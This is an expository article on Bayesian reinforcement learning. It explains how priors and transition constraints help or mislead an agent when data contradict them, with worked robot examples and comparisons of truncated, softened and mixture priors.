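# Prior knowledge about an environment that the data may contradict: how Bayesian learning agents can use it and overrule it

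## What does it mean for an agent's prior knowledge to be wrong?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes what happens, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. This problem is called reinforcement learning. The agent can start with some knowledge of its environment. An engineer may know roughly how often a robot's grip fails, and an earlier task may have left records of how doors, floors or machines respond. Bayesian methods turn that knowledge into a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might behave, and revise it into a posterior as observations arrive. Correct prior knowledge saves a great deal of trial and error. The effect of incorrect knowledge depends heavily on how the designer wrote it down. Some versions of a false belief fade after a few dozen observations, while others persist however many observations the agent makes.

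### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a distribution over starting states, a distribution over rewards for each action in each state, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ next after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

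A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could compute the best policy without any learning, by solving

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. An error in $P$ feeds directly into $V^*$, and from there into the choice of action. In practice the agent has to estimate $P$ while it acts.

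A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A robot crosses a building many times, by either a shortcut or a safe route. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it doesn't, while the safe route always gives 0.7. The robot knows everything except $p$, the probability that the shortcut succeeds, and should take the shortcut exactly when $p$ is above 0.7. In fact $p$ is 0.5, so the shortcut yields 0.2 less per trip on average than the safe route. The robot has tried the shortcut 20 times so far and got through 10 times. Because one trip has no effect on the next, this is the simplest kind of MDP, called a bandit problem. In a larger MDP, the agent faces the same estimation problem for every action in every state.

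### Learning by counting

The obvious estimate of $p$ is the observed fraction, 10 out of 20. A Bayesian agent combines that fraction with its prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each candidate value of $p$ is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if $p$ had that value.

For an outcome with two possibilities, the convenient prior is the Beta($\alpha, \beta$) distribution, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. After the agent sees $x$ successes in $n$ attempts, the posterior is Beta($\alpha + x$, $\beta + n - x$). So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ behave like counts of imaginary successes and failures that the agent saw before it began, and learning adds real ones. The posterior mean is $(\alpha + x)/(\alpha + \beta + n)$. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the robot's record gives Beta(11, 11) and a mean of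 11/22, or 0.5.

When an action can lead to more than two next states, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one count per next state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the predicted probability of moving to $s'$ as the count for $s'$ divided by the sum of the counts. Sunmola (2012), in *Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information*, gives an example in which a repair can leave an agent healthy, ill or dead. Counts of (2, 2, 2) give each outcome a mean probability of one third. Counts of (14, 46, 10), which 64 further observations could produce, give 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14. The standard deviation for the probability of illness also falls, from about 0.18 to about 0.06. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives setting every count to 1 as the common default for a designer with no particular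 knowledge.

The total of the prior counts, $\alpha_0$, controls how stubborn the prior is. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration by Bayesian agents, writes out the decomposition, which amounts to

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha_0}\,(\text{observed frequency}) + \frac{\alpha_0}{n+\alpha_0}\,(\text{prior mean}).$$

The prior's share falls towards zero as $n$ grows, however poor the prior mean was. But it falls slowly when $\alpha_0$ is large, and the formula holds only for a prior that spreads over all possible values of the probabilities, as an ordinary Dirichlet does.

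### Kinds of transition constraint

Experts seldom think in imaginary counts and are more likely to know that a move works at least 85% of the time, or that one outcome is rarer than another. Sunmola calls such statements transition constraints. Absolute constraints restrict one probability, and relative constraints compare several. Most of the examples below use the thesis's hospital robot, which can end up in any of three states when it tries to dock, with probabilities $p_{11}$, $p_{12}$ and $p_{13}$.

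- A bound: $0.87 \le p_{13} \le 0.97$.
- A known value: $p_{11} = 0.07$.
- An equality: a move north succeeds exactly as often as a move east, whatever that common probability is.
- An ordering: $p_{13} \ge 10\,p_{12} \ge p_{11}$.

Some statements fit more than one category. The statement that success has a probability of at least 0.8 is a bound, but it also implies an ordering, because success must then be more likely than all other outcomes combined.

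Because probabilities sum to 1, constraints on the probabilities of some outcomes narrow the possible range for the others. Before the robot has docked at all, Sunmola deduces from the docking statements that $p_{12}$ lies between 0.007 and 0.06 and that $p_{13}$ is at most 0.923. If the known value 0.07 is wrong, the ranges deduced for the other two outcomes are wrong too.

Similar objects appear under other names. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines an interval MDP as an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on every transition probability. A later tutorial, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), uses the term "uncertainty set" for any set of transition probabilities that remain plausible, for instance given a historical dataset. An uncertainty set of that kind contains the probabilities that past data leave open, whereas somebody asserts a transition constraint in advance,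 and new data may contradict it.

They do disagree in the robot's case. An expert has said the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.85 to 0.95. Even at 0.85, only about one in 4,000 runs of 20 attempts would have 10 or fewer successes.

The expert could instead be too pessimistic, saying 0.45 to 0.55 when the truth is 0.9. The robot then loses 0.2 on every trip by the safe route, the same loss per trip as when the expert is too optimistic. But a robot that trusts the optimistic expert keeps trying the shortcut and sees how it turns out, while a robot that trusts the pessimistic expert has no reason to try it.

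### Three different faults

"The prior is wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose the designer treats the optimistic expert's claim as certain. Sunmola's constrained prior does this by keeping the Dirichlet density inside the constraint, setting it to zero outside, and rescaling. The true value, 0.5, then has prior probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability of 0.5 is also zero. However many attempts the robot makes, its estimate stays at 0.85 or above and it keeps taking the shortcut. Statisticians have long warned against excluding the truth in this way. Lindley named the warning Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013)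 states the rule precisely: every neighbourhood of the true parameter, however small, must have positive prior probability.

A prior that obeys Cromwell's rule can still do harm, because it may give the truth very little weight. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, describe a way to soften an expert's bounds. They ask for an interval that holds with "virtual certainty" and read that as a probability of, say, 0.99. They then place the prior's peak at a chosen point, such as the middle of the interval, and solve for the Beta distribution that fits. For an interval from 0.25 to 0.75 they get Beta(12, 12), equivalent to 24 imaginary attempts. The robot's expert gave a much narrower interval, for which the same method yields roughly Beta(244, 28), or 272 imaginary attempts.

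The 20 real attempts hardly move a prior like that. The posterior mean is still about 0.87, with the prior supplying 93% of the weight. If half of all attempts continue to succeed, the estimate drops below 0.7 only after about 270 attempts in total, so the robot makes about 250 more trips by the wrong route and loses about 50 units of reward. The data do eventually overrule this prior, which they could not do if it excluded the truth, but a robot with only 100 trips to make would finish them before that happened.

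Statisticians call such a clash a prior-data conflict. In *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) say that a conflict occurs when the prior puts all its mass in the tails of the likelihood, among values that explain the data badly. They point out that the prior's influence grows as the conflict gets worse, when one would want it to shrink. They also argue that a conflict deserves attention even when there are enough data to outweigh the prior, because it shows that something went wrong when the expert's knowledge was written down.

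*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a stricter definition of a wrong prior, under which a prior is misspecified whenever it differs from the distribution that generated the true parameters. This suits a fleet of robots sent to many buildings, where success rates vary from one building to the next and a prior can match or miss that variation. For one robot in one building, if $p$ is a single fixed number, every prior that spreads its probability over more than one value counts as misspecified, including the flat prior. In that setting it is more useful to know whether the data will overrule the prior, and after how many observations.

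The likelihood, the assumed form of the data, can also be wrong. Counting treats the 20 attempts as interchangeable, each with the same success probability $p$. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for whole MDPs when they take the transition probabilities to be stationary, or fixed over time. Suppose somebody locks a door on the shortcut every evening, and the robot's record is ten successes by day and ten failures by night. The posterior is still Beta(11, 11) with mean 0.5, so the robot settles on the safe route, which earns 0.7 a trip. With as many trips by night as by day, a robot that used the shortcut by day and the safe route by night would average 0.85, but no prior over a single number $p$ can lead the robot to that policy.

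Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines a model as correctly specified when some value of its parameters generated the data. Otherwise, the posterior typically settles on the value closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution provide evidence against another. More data only make the posterior more confident about that value. Jewson therefore considers a wrong likelihood more troublesome than a wrong prior, at least in models with finitely many parameters. For reinforcement learning, *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures misspecification as the average KL divergence between the model and the true dynamics at the parameter value that makes it smallest. If that number is above zero, the model cannot represent the environment.

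The line between the prior and the likelihood is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) lists an appropriate prior, an appropriate likelihood and an unlimited computing budget as separate assumptions behind standard Bayesian inference, and adds that the first two never hold literally. But a hard constraint can be assigned to either the prior or the likelihood. One can describe the robot's model as "$p$ is anything from 0 to 1, with a prior that is zero outside 0.85 to 0.95", or as "$p$ is a number from 0.85 to 0.95". The calculations are identical, but under the second description, Jewson's definition makes the model itself misspecified. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) combines the two conditions, stating that the posterior converges on the true parameter only if the likelihood is right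 and the parameter lies within the prior's support, the region to which the prior gives some probability.

So more data will not fix a prior that excludes the truth, just as it will not fix a wrong likelihood, but the prior is much easier to repair. The designer of the shortcut robot only has to give some probability back to the values that the constraint removed, whereas the designer of the robot with the locked door has to think of including the time of day. Nott and colleagues recommend checking the likelihood before looking for a prior-data conflict, because no prior can fix inference from a poor model. Methods for letting data overrule a transition constraint apply after that check, since they assume that the counting model is sound and deal with truths that the prior excludes or underweights.

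### The problem Sunmola left open

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham (April 2012), Sunmola tried to speed up learning by giving the agent constraints and old data. The thesis assumes throughout that the constraints are known and consistent with the new environment, and its algorithms and experiments rely on this assumption. Sunmola calls environments that satisfy the constraints "plausible", and notes that in conversation the word can also mean specious.

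On the last page of the text, Sunmola writes that the assumption may fail in practice, and that the data may give strong evidence that the constraints are partly or completely untrue. Sunmola calls for methods that reflect uncertainty about the constraints themselves, and that either let estimates contradict them or allow a sensible compromise between constrained and unconstrained estimates. The thesis's background chapter mentions one possible ingredient, contaminated priors, which mix a base prior with a class of alternatives to guard against a poor choice of the base. The treatment of constraints does not use them.

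In the robot's case the unconstrained estimate is 0.5, and a flat prior cut off at 0.85 and 0.95 gives a constrained estimate of about 0.86. Letting the data contradict the expert means moving to 0.5 and taking the safe route. With a compromise, the choice of route depends on whether the combined estimate is above or below 0.7. The plain average of the two estimates is 0.68, so the robot takes the safe route, but a 60% weight on the expert's side gives 0.72 and the robot returns to the shortcut. A rule for compromise therefore needs a principled way to set the weight. Sunmola's closing paragraph does not mention a further difficulty, which arises when the expert is pessimistic. A robot that starts from that expert's range of 0.45 to 0.55 prefers the safe route from the first trip, and if it never tries the shortcut, it has no unconstrained estimate to compromise with.

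## What does a fixed constraint gain when it is true, and cost when it is false?

Treating the expert's range of 0.85 to 0.95 as certain gives the shortcut robot a good start if the expert is right. A flat distribution over that range has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and measuring a rate near 0.9 that precisely by counting successes would take about 108 attempts. If the expert is wrong, the robot starts with the same precision around the wrong value, and further attempts only increase that precision.

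### Putting a constraint into the prior

Sunmola's constrained prior is called a truncated Dirichlet distribution. Suppose an action can lead to $N$ next states with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and the agent holds a count $m_i$ for each. With a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ on each probability, the density is

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_N) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z}\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,m_i-1} & \text{if } l_i \le p_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

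where the probabilities sum to 1 and $Z$ is whatever number makes the total probability 1. Each observed transition still adds one to a count, but the bounds never move.

An expert may not state bounds on each probability directly. Sunmola derives them by solving two linear programs per probability, which give the smallest and largest values consistent with all the expert's statements. This conversion can lose information. If an expert says only that $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3$, the resulting bounds are 1/3 to 1 for $p_1$, 0 to 1/2 for $p_2$ and 0 to 1/3 for $p_3$. The values (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) satisfy all three bounds but violate the ordering, so orderings need a separate method.

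With several outcomes, the mean and spread of the truncated distribution usually have no convenient formula, so the agent has to estimate them from random samples. The obvious method is rejection sampling, which draws from the ordinary Dirichlet and discards draws outside the bounds. This is slow when the constraint is tight, and slower still when the data conflict with it. After 10 successes in 20 attempts, the shortcut robot's unconstrained posterior is Beta(11, 11), which puts only about 1/14,000 of its probability between 0.85 and 0.95, so the sampler would discard about 14,000 draws for each one it kept.

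For two outcomes Sunmola avoids the waste by drawing directly from the permitted range. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the Beta, so that $F(x)$ is the probability that $p$ is below $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a random number between 0 and 1. Then

$$p = F^{-1}\big(F(l) + \zeta\,[F(u)-F(l)]\big)$$

is a draw from the truncated Beta. For more outcomes the sampler changes one coordinate at a time, a technique called Gibbs sampling. Take the hospital robot and suppose the bounds on its three docking outcomes are 0.01 to 0.30, 0.05 to 0.40 and 0.85 to 0.93. The sampler starts from a permitted point such as (0.05, 0.07, 0.88). It holds the middle probability at 0.07, which leaves 0.93 for the other two to share. Since the last probability must be at least 0.85, the first can be at most 0.08, so the sampler draws it from a truncated Beta between 0.01 and 0.08 and gives the remainder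 to the last. Then it holds the first probability fixed and redraws the middle one in the same way. After many rounds the points visited are a sample from the whole truncated distribution.

A designer who sees a rejection sampler discard 14,000 draws in a row can tell that something is wrong. The direct method is more efficient but lacks this warning sign, because it returns values between 0.85 and 0.95 equally fast whether the data support the constraint or contradict it.

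Gibbs sampling also handles orderings, because the current values of a probability's neighbours in the ordering become its bounds. In one experiment, Sunmola instead uses the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which dates from 1955. It starts from the observed frequencies, arranged in the order the expert claims. Wherever two neighbours break the order, it replaces both with their average, repeating until no pair breaks the order. Suppose the expert claims that outcome A is at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C, and 20 trials give frequencies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The algorithm pools B and C and returns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the ordering is true, C occurred more often than B by chance, and averaging removes some of that sampling error. The algorithm is fast, but Sunmola notes that constrained estimates of this type lie on the boundary of the constraint, and the standard theory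 for judging their uncertainty does not apply.

### Optimism inside the constraint

Even with a good estimate, an agent still needs a way to decide when to try something new. Sunmola's agents use an old heuristic called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means they act as if the environment were the most favourable one consistent with the evidence. The agent gets the reward if this optimism is right, and otherwise makes observations that lower its estimate.

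Sunmola builds on optimistic model selection, a version of this idea that Jeremy Wyatt published in 2001. It repeats three steps:

1. For each state and action, compute from the posterior an interval for every transition probability.
2. Rank the possible next states by how much reward the agent expects from them. Give the best one as much probability as the intervals permit, then the next best, and leave the rest at their lower limits.
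3. Recompute the values of the states under this favourable model, take the action that looks best, and add the observed transition to the counts.

The method also adds a fictitious state that represents outcomes the agent has not seen and gives the maximum reward forever. This draws the agent towards actions it has never tried.

Suppose the hospital robot's three docking outcomes have values 12, 40 and 80, with the intervals given above. The most favourable model gives the third outcome its upper limit of 0.93, the second 0.06 and the first 0.01, for an expected value of 76.9. Now add the constraint that the third outcome is at least as likely as the first, and the first at least as likely as the second. The second outcome's probability can't go below 0.05, so neither can the first's, and the best permitted model becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), with an expected value of 74.6. Wyatt's ranking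 procedure cannot take such an ordering into account. For constrained optimistic model selection, Sunmola therefore restates step 2 as a goal program, a linear optimisation that optimises its objectives in strict order of priority and can include any linear constraint.

A true constraint sharpens this agent's estimates and removes favourable models that the agent would otherwise have spent time disproving. But the agent's optimism also stops at the constraint's upper bound, so optimism doesn't protect the agent against an expert who is too pessimistic.

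### Experiments with true constraints

Sunmola's main test is a grid 4 cells wide and 3 high, with one cell blocked. The agent starts in a corner and receives a reward of −0.2 for each move, 1 at one exit and −1 at the other. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to one side. All the learners know the rewards but have to learn the transitions. The constrained learners also know that the probability of moving in the intended direction is between 0.85 and 0.95. Each configuration ran fifty times.

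The constraint improved learning, and the differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. The room for improvement was modest, since the unconstrained learner settled after about 500 steps anyway. Some learners also received counts from an earlier task that weighted all the neighbouring cells equally, although the intended cell is in fact much more likely than the others. More surprisingly, these counts made learning worse without the constraint but better with it. A plausible explanation is that the counts were accurate about which cells are within reach but wrong about how often moves succeed, and that the constraint overrode the error.

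The gain was much larger in a maintenance task, which Sunmola adapted from the engineering literature. A machine deteriorates through a series of conditions, and the agent decides whether to do nothing, carry out minimal maintenance or replace it. Under the ordering constraint, a machine in any condition is at least as likely to stay there as to get one step worse, at least as likely to get one step worse as two, and so on. The unconstrained learner needed over 50,000 steps to converge. The constrained learner, which used pooling, did significantly better, and Sunmola calls its performance "quite remarkable". This constraint is also the more realistic of the two, because engineers often know that small deteriorations are more common than large ones even if they could not estimate the probability of either.

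The evidence from a 15 by 15 grid is weaker. There the constrained agent knew the exact success probability, 0.94, and Sunmola compared it with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly and never estimates transition probabilities. The constrained agent did better, but the unconstrained optimistic learner also beat Q-learning on the small grid, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the constraint. Two later maze experiments isolate the constraint's effect. Agents there received transition patterns learned in another maze, either alone or with the exact value 0.94, and adding the constraint produced a large further improvement.

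Every constraint in these experiments was true, and the interval on the small grid was even centred on the correct value. The experiments therefore measure how much a constraint helps an agent when its designer has made no mistake.

One result hints at how much a false constraint could hurt an agent. Sunmola also computed the best policy for the small grid when moves succeed with probability 0.5, and it differs from the best policy for 0.9 in only two cells. So an agent that planned with 0.9 when the true probability was 0.5 would still choose the best action in almost every cell. The two exceptions are next to the exit with a penalty of 1, where a slip does the most damage.

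### Constraints inferred from an expert's behaviour

An expert's actions may reveal something about transition probabilities that the expert can't state. If an experienced doctor always chooses one treatment over another in a certain situation, the first probably works better. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) turn this inference into hard constraints in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*. They assume that the rewards are known, that the expert was near-optimal, and that the agent has only a fixed record of the expert's actions and their results.

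Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It depends on the transition probabilities. For each state in the record, the method accepts only those probabilities for which

- every action the expert took has a $Q$ at least $\epsilon$ higher than every action the expert did not take, and
- any two actions the expert took have $Q$ values within $\epsilon$ of each other.

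Raising $\epsilon$ loosens the second condition but tightens the first, so $\epsilon$ is not simply a tolerance for the expert's mistakes. An expert who avoided a treatment that was only slightly worse would satisfy the first condition if $\epsilon$ were small and violate it if $\epsilon$ were large.

The quick version of the method looks for the permitted transition probabilities closest to the observed frequencies. The Bayesian version samples from the posterior inside the constraint. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, an earlier workshop version by Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), used rejection sampling. In the later experiments, rejection sampling rejected nearly every draw, so Benac and colleagues switched to a sampler that moves through the space of transition probabilities and bounces off the constraint's boundaries. Its rejection rate was 20% to 60%.

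Benac and colleagues tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid, on ten randomly generated 15-state environments, and on hospital records of intensive-care patients with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). The records covered 1,684 admissions and gave about 100,000 transitions. They sorted patients into 36 states by oxygenation, blood pressure, consciousness and kidney function. The four actions were fluids, blood-pressure drugs, both or neither. The table gives the share of states in which each method's policy chose an acceptable action.

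| Method | 5 by 5 grid | Random environments | Hypotension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Unconstrained posterior | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Soft model of the expert | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Hard constraints, single estimate | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Hard constraints, posterior | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The soft model assumes that an expert chooses better actions more often, with no sharp line between good and bad ones.

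The two columns on the left are good evidence that true constraints help, because the researchers generated the data from an expert designed to be near-optimal and scored the policies against the real environment. The improvement is mostly in the choice of actions. In total variation distance, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, the constrained posterior on the grid was barely closer to the truth than the unconstrained one (159 against 160). The constraints put the actions in roughly the right order but added little information about the probabilities that determine that order, which matters when the goal changes. After the researchers reversed the rewards in the random environments, the constrained posterior chose acceptable actions in 38% of states, compared with 46% for counting alone.

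The perfect scores for hypotension mean much less. Nobody knows the true effect of each treatment on these patients, so the study counts an action as acceptable if clinicians took it at least 5% of the time in that state. The method then requires those same actions to come out best. Benac and colleagues had already proved in the workshop paper that estimates satisfying the constraints never lead to an action outside the expert's set, and they attributed their perfect scores there to this. Agreement with clinicians therefore can't show that the clinicians were near-optimal, or that patients would do better under the learned policy. The choice of $\epsilon$ has the same weakness, because the researchers picked the value that agreed best with clinicians' actions in held-out data.

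If the expert was not near-optimal, the constraints exclude the true environment. Suppose the shortcut robot's record comes from an operator who took the shortcut every time out of habit. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the method requires the shortcut to be worth at least 0.05 more than the safe route, so $p$ must be at least 0.75. The record of 10 successes in 20 gives 0.5, but the closest permitted value is 0.75. The robot therefore keeps taking the shortcut, as the operator did, because it falsely believes the shortcut is better.

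The record in that example contains evidence against the constraint, which someone could find by checking. But if doctors wrongly avoid a good treatment, the record has no results for that treatment to contradict the constraint. The method then sets the treatment's estimated effects low enough that avoiding it appears correct.

### The nearest permitted value

What a posterior does when the prior excludes the truth has been clear in outline since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. In well-behaved cases the set contains just one value, the one closest to the truth in KL divergence. For a success rate, the divergence of a candidate $p$ from the true rate $q$ is

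$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ this comes to 0.337 for a candidate of 0.85, 0.511 for 0.90 and 0.830 for 0.95. The differences between these values determine how fast the data separate the candidates. If half of all attempts succeed, $n$ attempts multiply the odds of 0.85 against 0.90 by $e^{0.174n}$, which is 33 after 20 attempts and about 37 million after 100, so the posterior concentrates on 0.85. The data favour 0.5 over 0.85 by a factor of 840 after 20 attempts and about 400 trillion after 100, but 0.5 has a prior probability of zero, so Bayes' rule keeps its posterior probability at zero.

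The next table shows how the robot's estimate of $p$ changes if half of its attempts keep succeeding. The constrained prior is flat between 0.85 and 0.95, and the unconstrained one is flat between 0 and 1.

| Attempts | Constrained mean | Constrained standard deviation | Unconstrained mean | Unconstrained standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.029 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 0.864 | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.104 |
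| 100 | 0.853 | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.850 | 0.0004 | 0.500 | 0.016 |

At 0.2 per attempt, the constrained robot loses about 200 units of reward over 1,000 trips. It has a record of 500 failures in memory, so it doesn't lack evidence, yet it becomes steadily more certain. After 1,000 attempts its standard deviation is over forty times smaller than that of the unconstrained robot, even though the unconstrained robot is right.

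That extra confidence arises because the nearest permitted value lies on the edge of the permitted region. The posterior piles up there, and its width shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior of a wrong model approaches a normal distribution around the nearest permitted value, provided that value lies in the interior of the region. Even in the interior, the stated uncertainty is unreliable. In the paper's example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1, but the data have a different variance. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% posterior interval contains the nearest permitted value only about 49% of the time. A designer therefore can't rely on the posterior's width to detect a false constraint.

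A true constraint spares the agent a period of learning, which was about 500 steps on Sunmola's small grid and over 50,000 in the maintenance task. After that, an unconstrained learner does just as well. A false constraint, however, can keep reducing reward for as long as the agent operates. Fixing the constraint may still be worth the risk for a short task, but if the agent will run for years, even a small chance that the constraint is false deserves a lot of weight.

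A false constraint does not always lead to worse decisions. If the shortcut really succeeded 80% of the time, the expert's range would still exclude the true rate and the posterior would still settle on 0.85, but the robot would be right to take the shortcut. The robot loses only when the best action differs between the nearest permitted environment and the real one.

With more than two outcomes, the error can spread to probabilities that the expert never mentioned. Suppose the hospital robot's docking outcomes really have probabilities 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70, and the only constraint fixes the first at 0.07. The nearest permitted model scales up the other two, to about 0.04 and 0.89. The robot then overestimates its chance of the third outcome by 19 percentage points because of a mistake about the first. A false ordering makes the model treat unequal probabilities as equal. If A, B and C have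 true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and the expert claims that A is the most likely and C the least, pooling first averages B and C to 0.35. That exceeds A's 0.3, so pooling then averages all three to a third each. A million more trials would give the same answer, even though C happens half the time.

Convergence to a single nearest value requires conditions, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states for a finite list of candidate models: each has positive prior probability and a finite KL divergence from the truth, and one is strictly closer than the others. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows a similar result for much larger models, where the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support with the smallest divergence. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the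 usual assumption about the prior does not guarantee this. Counts of successes and failures are an easy case because their models belong to the exponential family, which Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found to be well behaved under mild assumptions.

Even so, two values can be equally close to the truth. Suppose an expert says that the shortcut is either excellent or hopeless, with $p$ equal to 0.85 or 0.15, and the truth is 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds of 0.85 against 0.15 by 5.7 and each failure divides them by 5.7, so the odds depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. That difference wanders like the running total of a coin-tossing game. An observer who kept recording attempts would keep swinging between near-certainty that the shortcut is excellent and near-certainty that it is hopeless. Berk gives a similar example, in which the posterior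 stays within the set of nearest values but does not converge to any fixed distribution over it.

### When something impossible happens

All of these failures are silent, because a robot that believes in a success rate of 0.85 to 0.95 can explain any single failure as bad luck. The outcome is different when the expert says that the shortcut always works and the designer sets $p$ to exactly 1. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a set $A$ of parameter values as

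$$P(A \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\int_A P(\text{data} \mid p)\,\pi(p)\,dp}{\int P(\text{data} \mid p)\,\pi(p)\,dp},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior and the lower integral runs over every value. (For a prior concentrated on one value, the integrals become single terms.) At the robot's first failure, the only permitted value gives the data a probability of zero. The numerator is zero for every set $A$, and so is the denominator. The rule does not return a bad answer here. It returns no answer at all, and there is no posterior for the robot to act on. In terms of KL divergence, the one permitted model is infinitely far from the truth, so the theorem about the nearest model does not apply either.

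This breakdown may come late. If the shortcut really works 99% of the time, the robot has an even chance of getting through its first 69 attempts without a failure, and a designer might well have finished testing by then. When a failure does occur, the program may stop with an error or pass an undefined number to the planner, depending on how it was written. A program that stores only counts may add one to the count for the outcome the prior had ruled out and carry on without any warning, which is sensible but no longer follows from the prior.

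If only some of the permitted values make an event impossible, Bayes' rule still works, and observing the event rules out those values permanently. This is correct if the observation is accurate, but a single faulty sensor reading can permanently rule out the true value.

A computer can run into the same trouble with the range from 0.85 to 0.95, even though that range makes no outcome impossible. After 200 attempts, half of them successful, the unconstrained posterior has so little probability above 0.85 that $F(0.85)$ and $F(0.95)$ both round to 1 in double-precision arithmetic. The direct sampling formula then returns $F^{-1}(1)$, which is 1 and lies outside the constraint. A programmer can avoid this by working with logarithms or with the upper tail of the distribution. The sampler then returns values just above 0.85 again, but this fix also removes the invalid value, which was the only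 sign that the expert was wrong.

Cromwell's rule, the warning against prior probabilities of zero, applies both to outcomes and to the possible values of each outcome's probability. Designers usually follow it for outcomes. Sunmola's agents start with a count of at least 1 even for cells they can't reach in one move, and Benac and colleagues add 0.001 to every count, so no single transition can halt the calculation. But the hard constraints in both studies break the rule for the probabilities, because they give whole ranges of values no weight. A mixture prior, which leaves some weight on every value, follows the rule in both cases.

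## How can the data be allowed to override a constraint?

A designer who accepts Cromwell's rule still has to decide how much weight to give the values that a constraint rules out, and how to spread that weight among them. The spread matters more than the amount. Three constructions are common: a mixture of two priors, a boundary with its own probability distribution, and a penalty that grows with distance from the permitted range. With all three, enough data will override the constraint, but on the robot's record one of them needs 8 attempts and another about 155.

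### A mixture of two priors

In a mixture, the designer states a probability $w$ that the constraint is true and writes

$$\pi(p) = w\,\pi_C(p) + (1-w)\,\pi_U(p),$$

where $\pi_C$ is zero outside the constraint and $\pi_U$ covers every possible value. Bayes' rule updates each part separately and also updates the weight between them. If $L(p)$ is the likelihood, then $m_C = \int L(p)\,\pi_C(p)\,dp$ is the average likelihood under the constraint, $m_U$ is the same average under the unconstrained prior, and the new weight $w'$ satisfies

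$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{m_C}{m_U}.$$

The last ratio is the Bayes factor for the constraint.

Suppose the shortcut robot's designer is 95% sure of the expert's range and uses uniform densities, from 0.85 to 0.95 for $\pi_C$ and from 0 to 1 for $\pi_U$. The record of 10 successes in 20 has an average likelihood of about $1.8\times10^{-10}$ under the first and $2.6\times10^{-7}$ under the second, so the Bayes factor is about 0.0007. It turns prior odds of 19 to 1 for the expert into odds of 75 to 1 against. The constraint's probability falls to about 1.3%, and the estimate is

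$$0.013\times0.864 + 0.987\times0.5 \approx 0.505.$$

The robot would have changed its route well before that. With 2 successes in 4 attempts, the constraint still has a probability of 83% and the estimate is 0.82. With 4 successes in 8, the probability is 52% and the estimate is 0.69, just low enough for the safe route. The mixture robot also becomes less certain while the evidence contradicts the expert. Its posterior's standard deviation rises from 0.11 at the start to 0.22 after eight attempts, then falls back to 0.11 by the twentieth. Under the hard constraint, the standard deviation only shrank.

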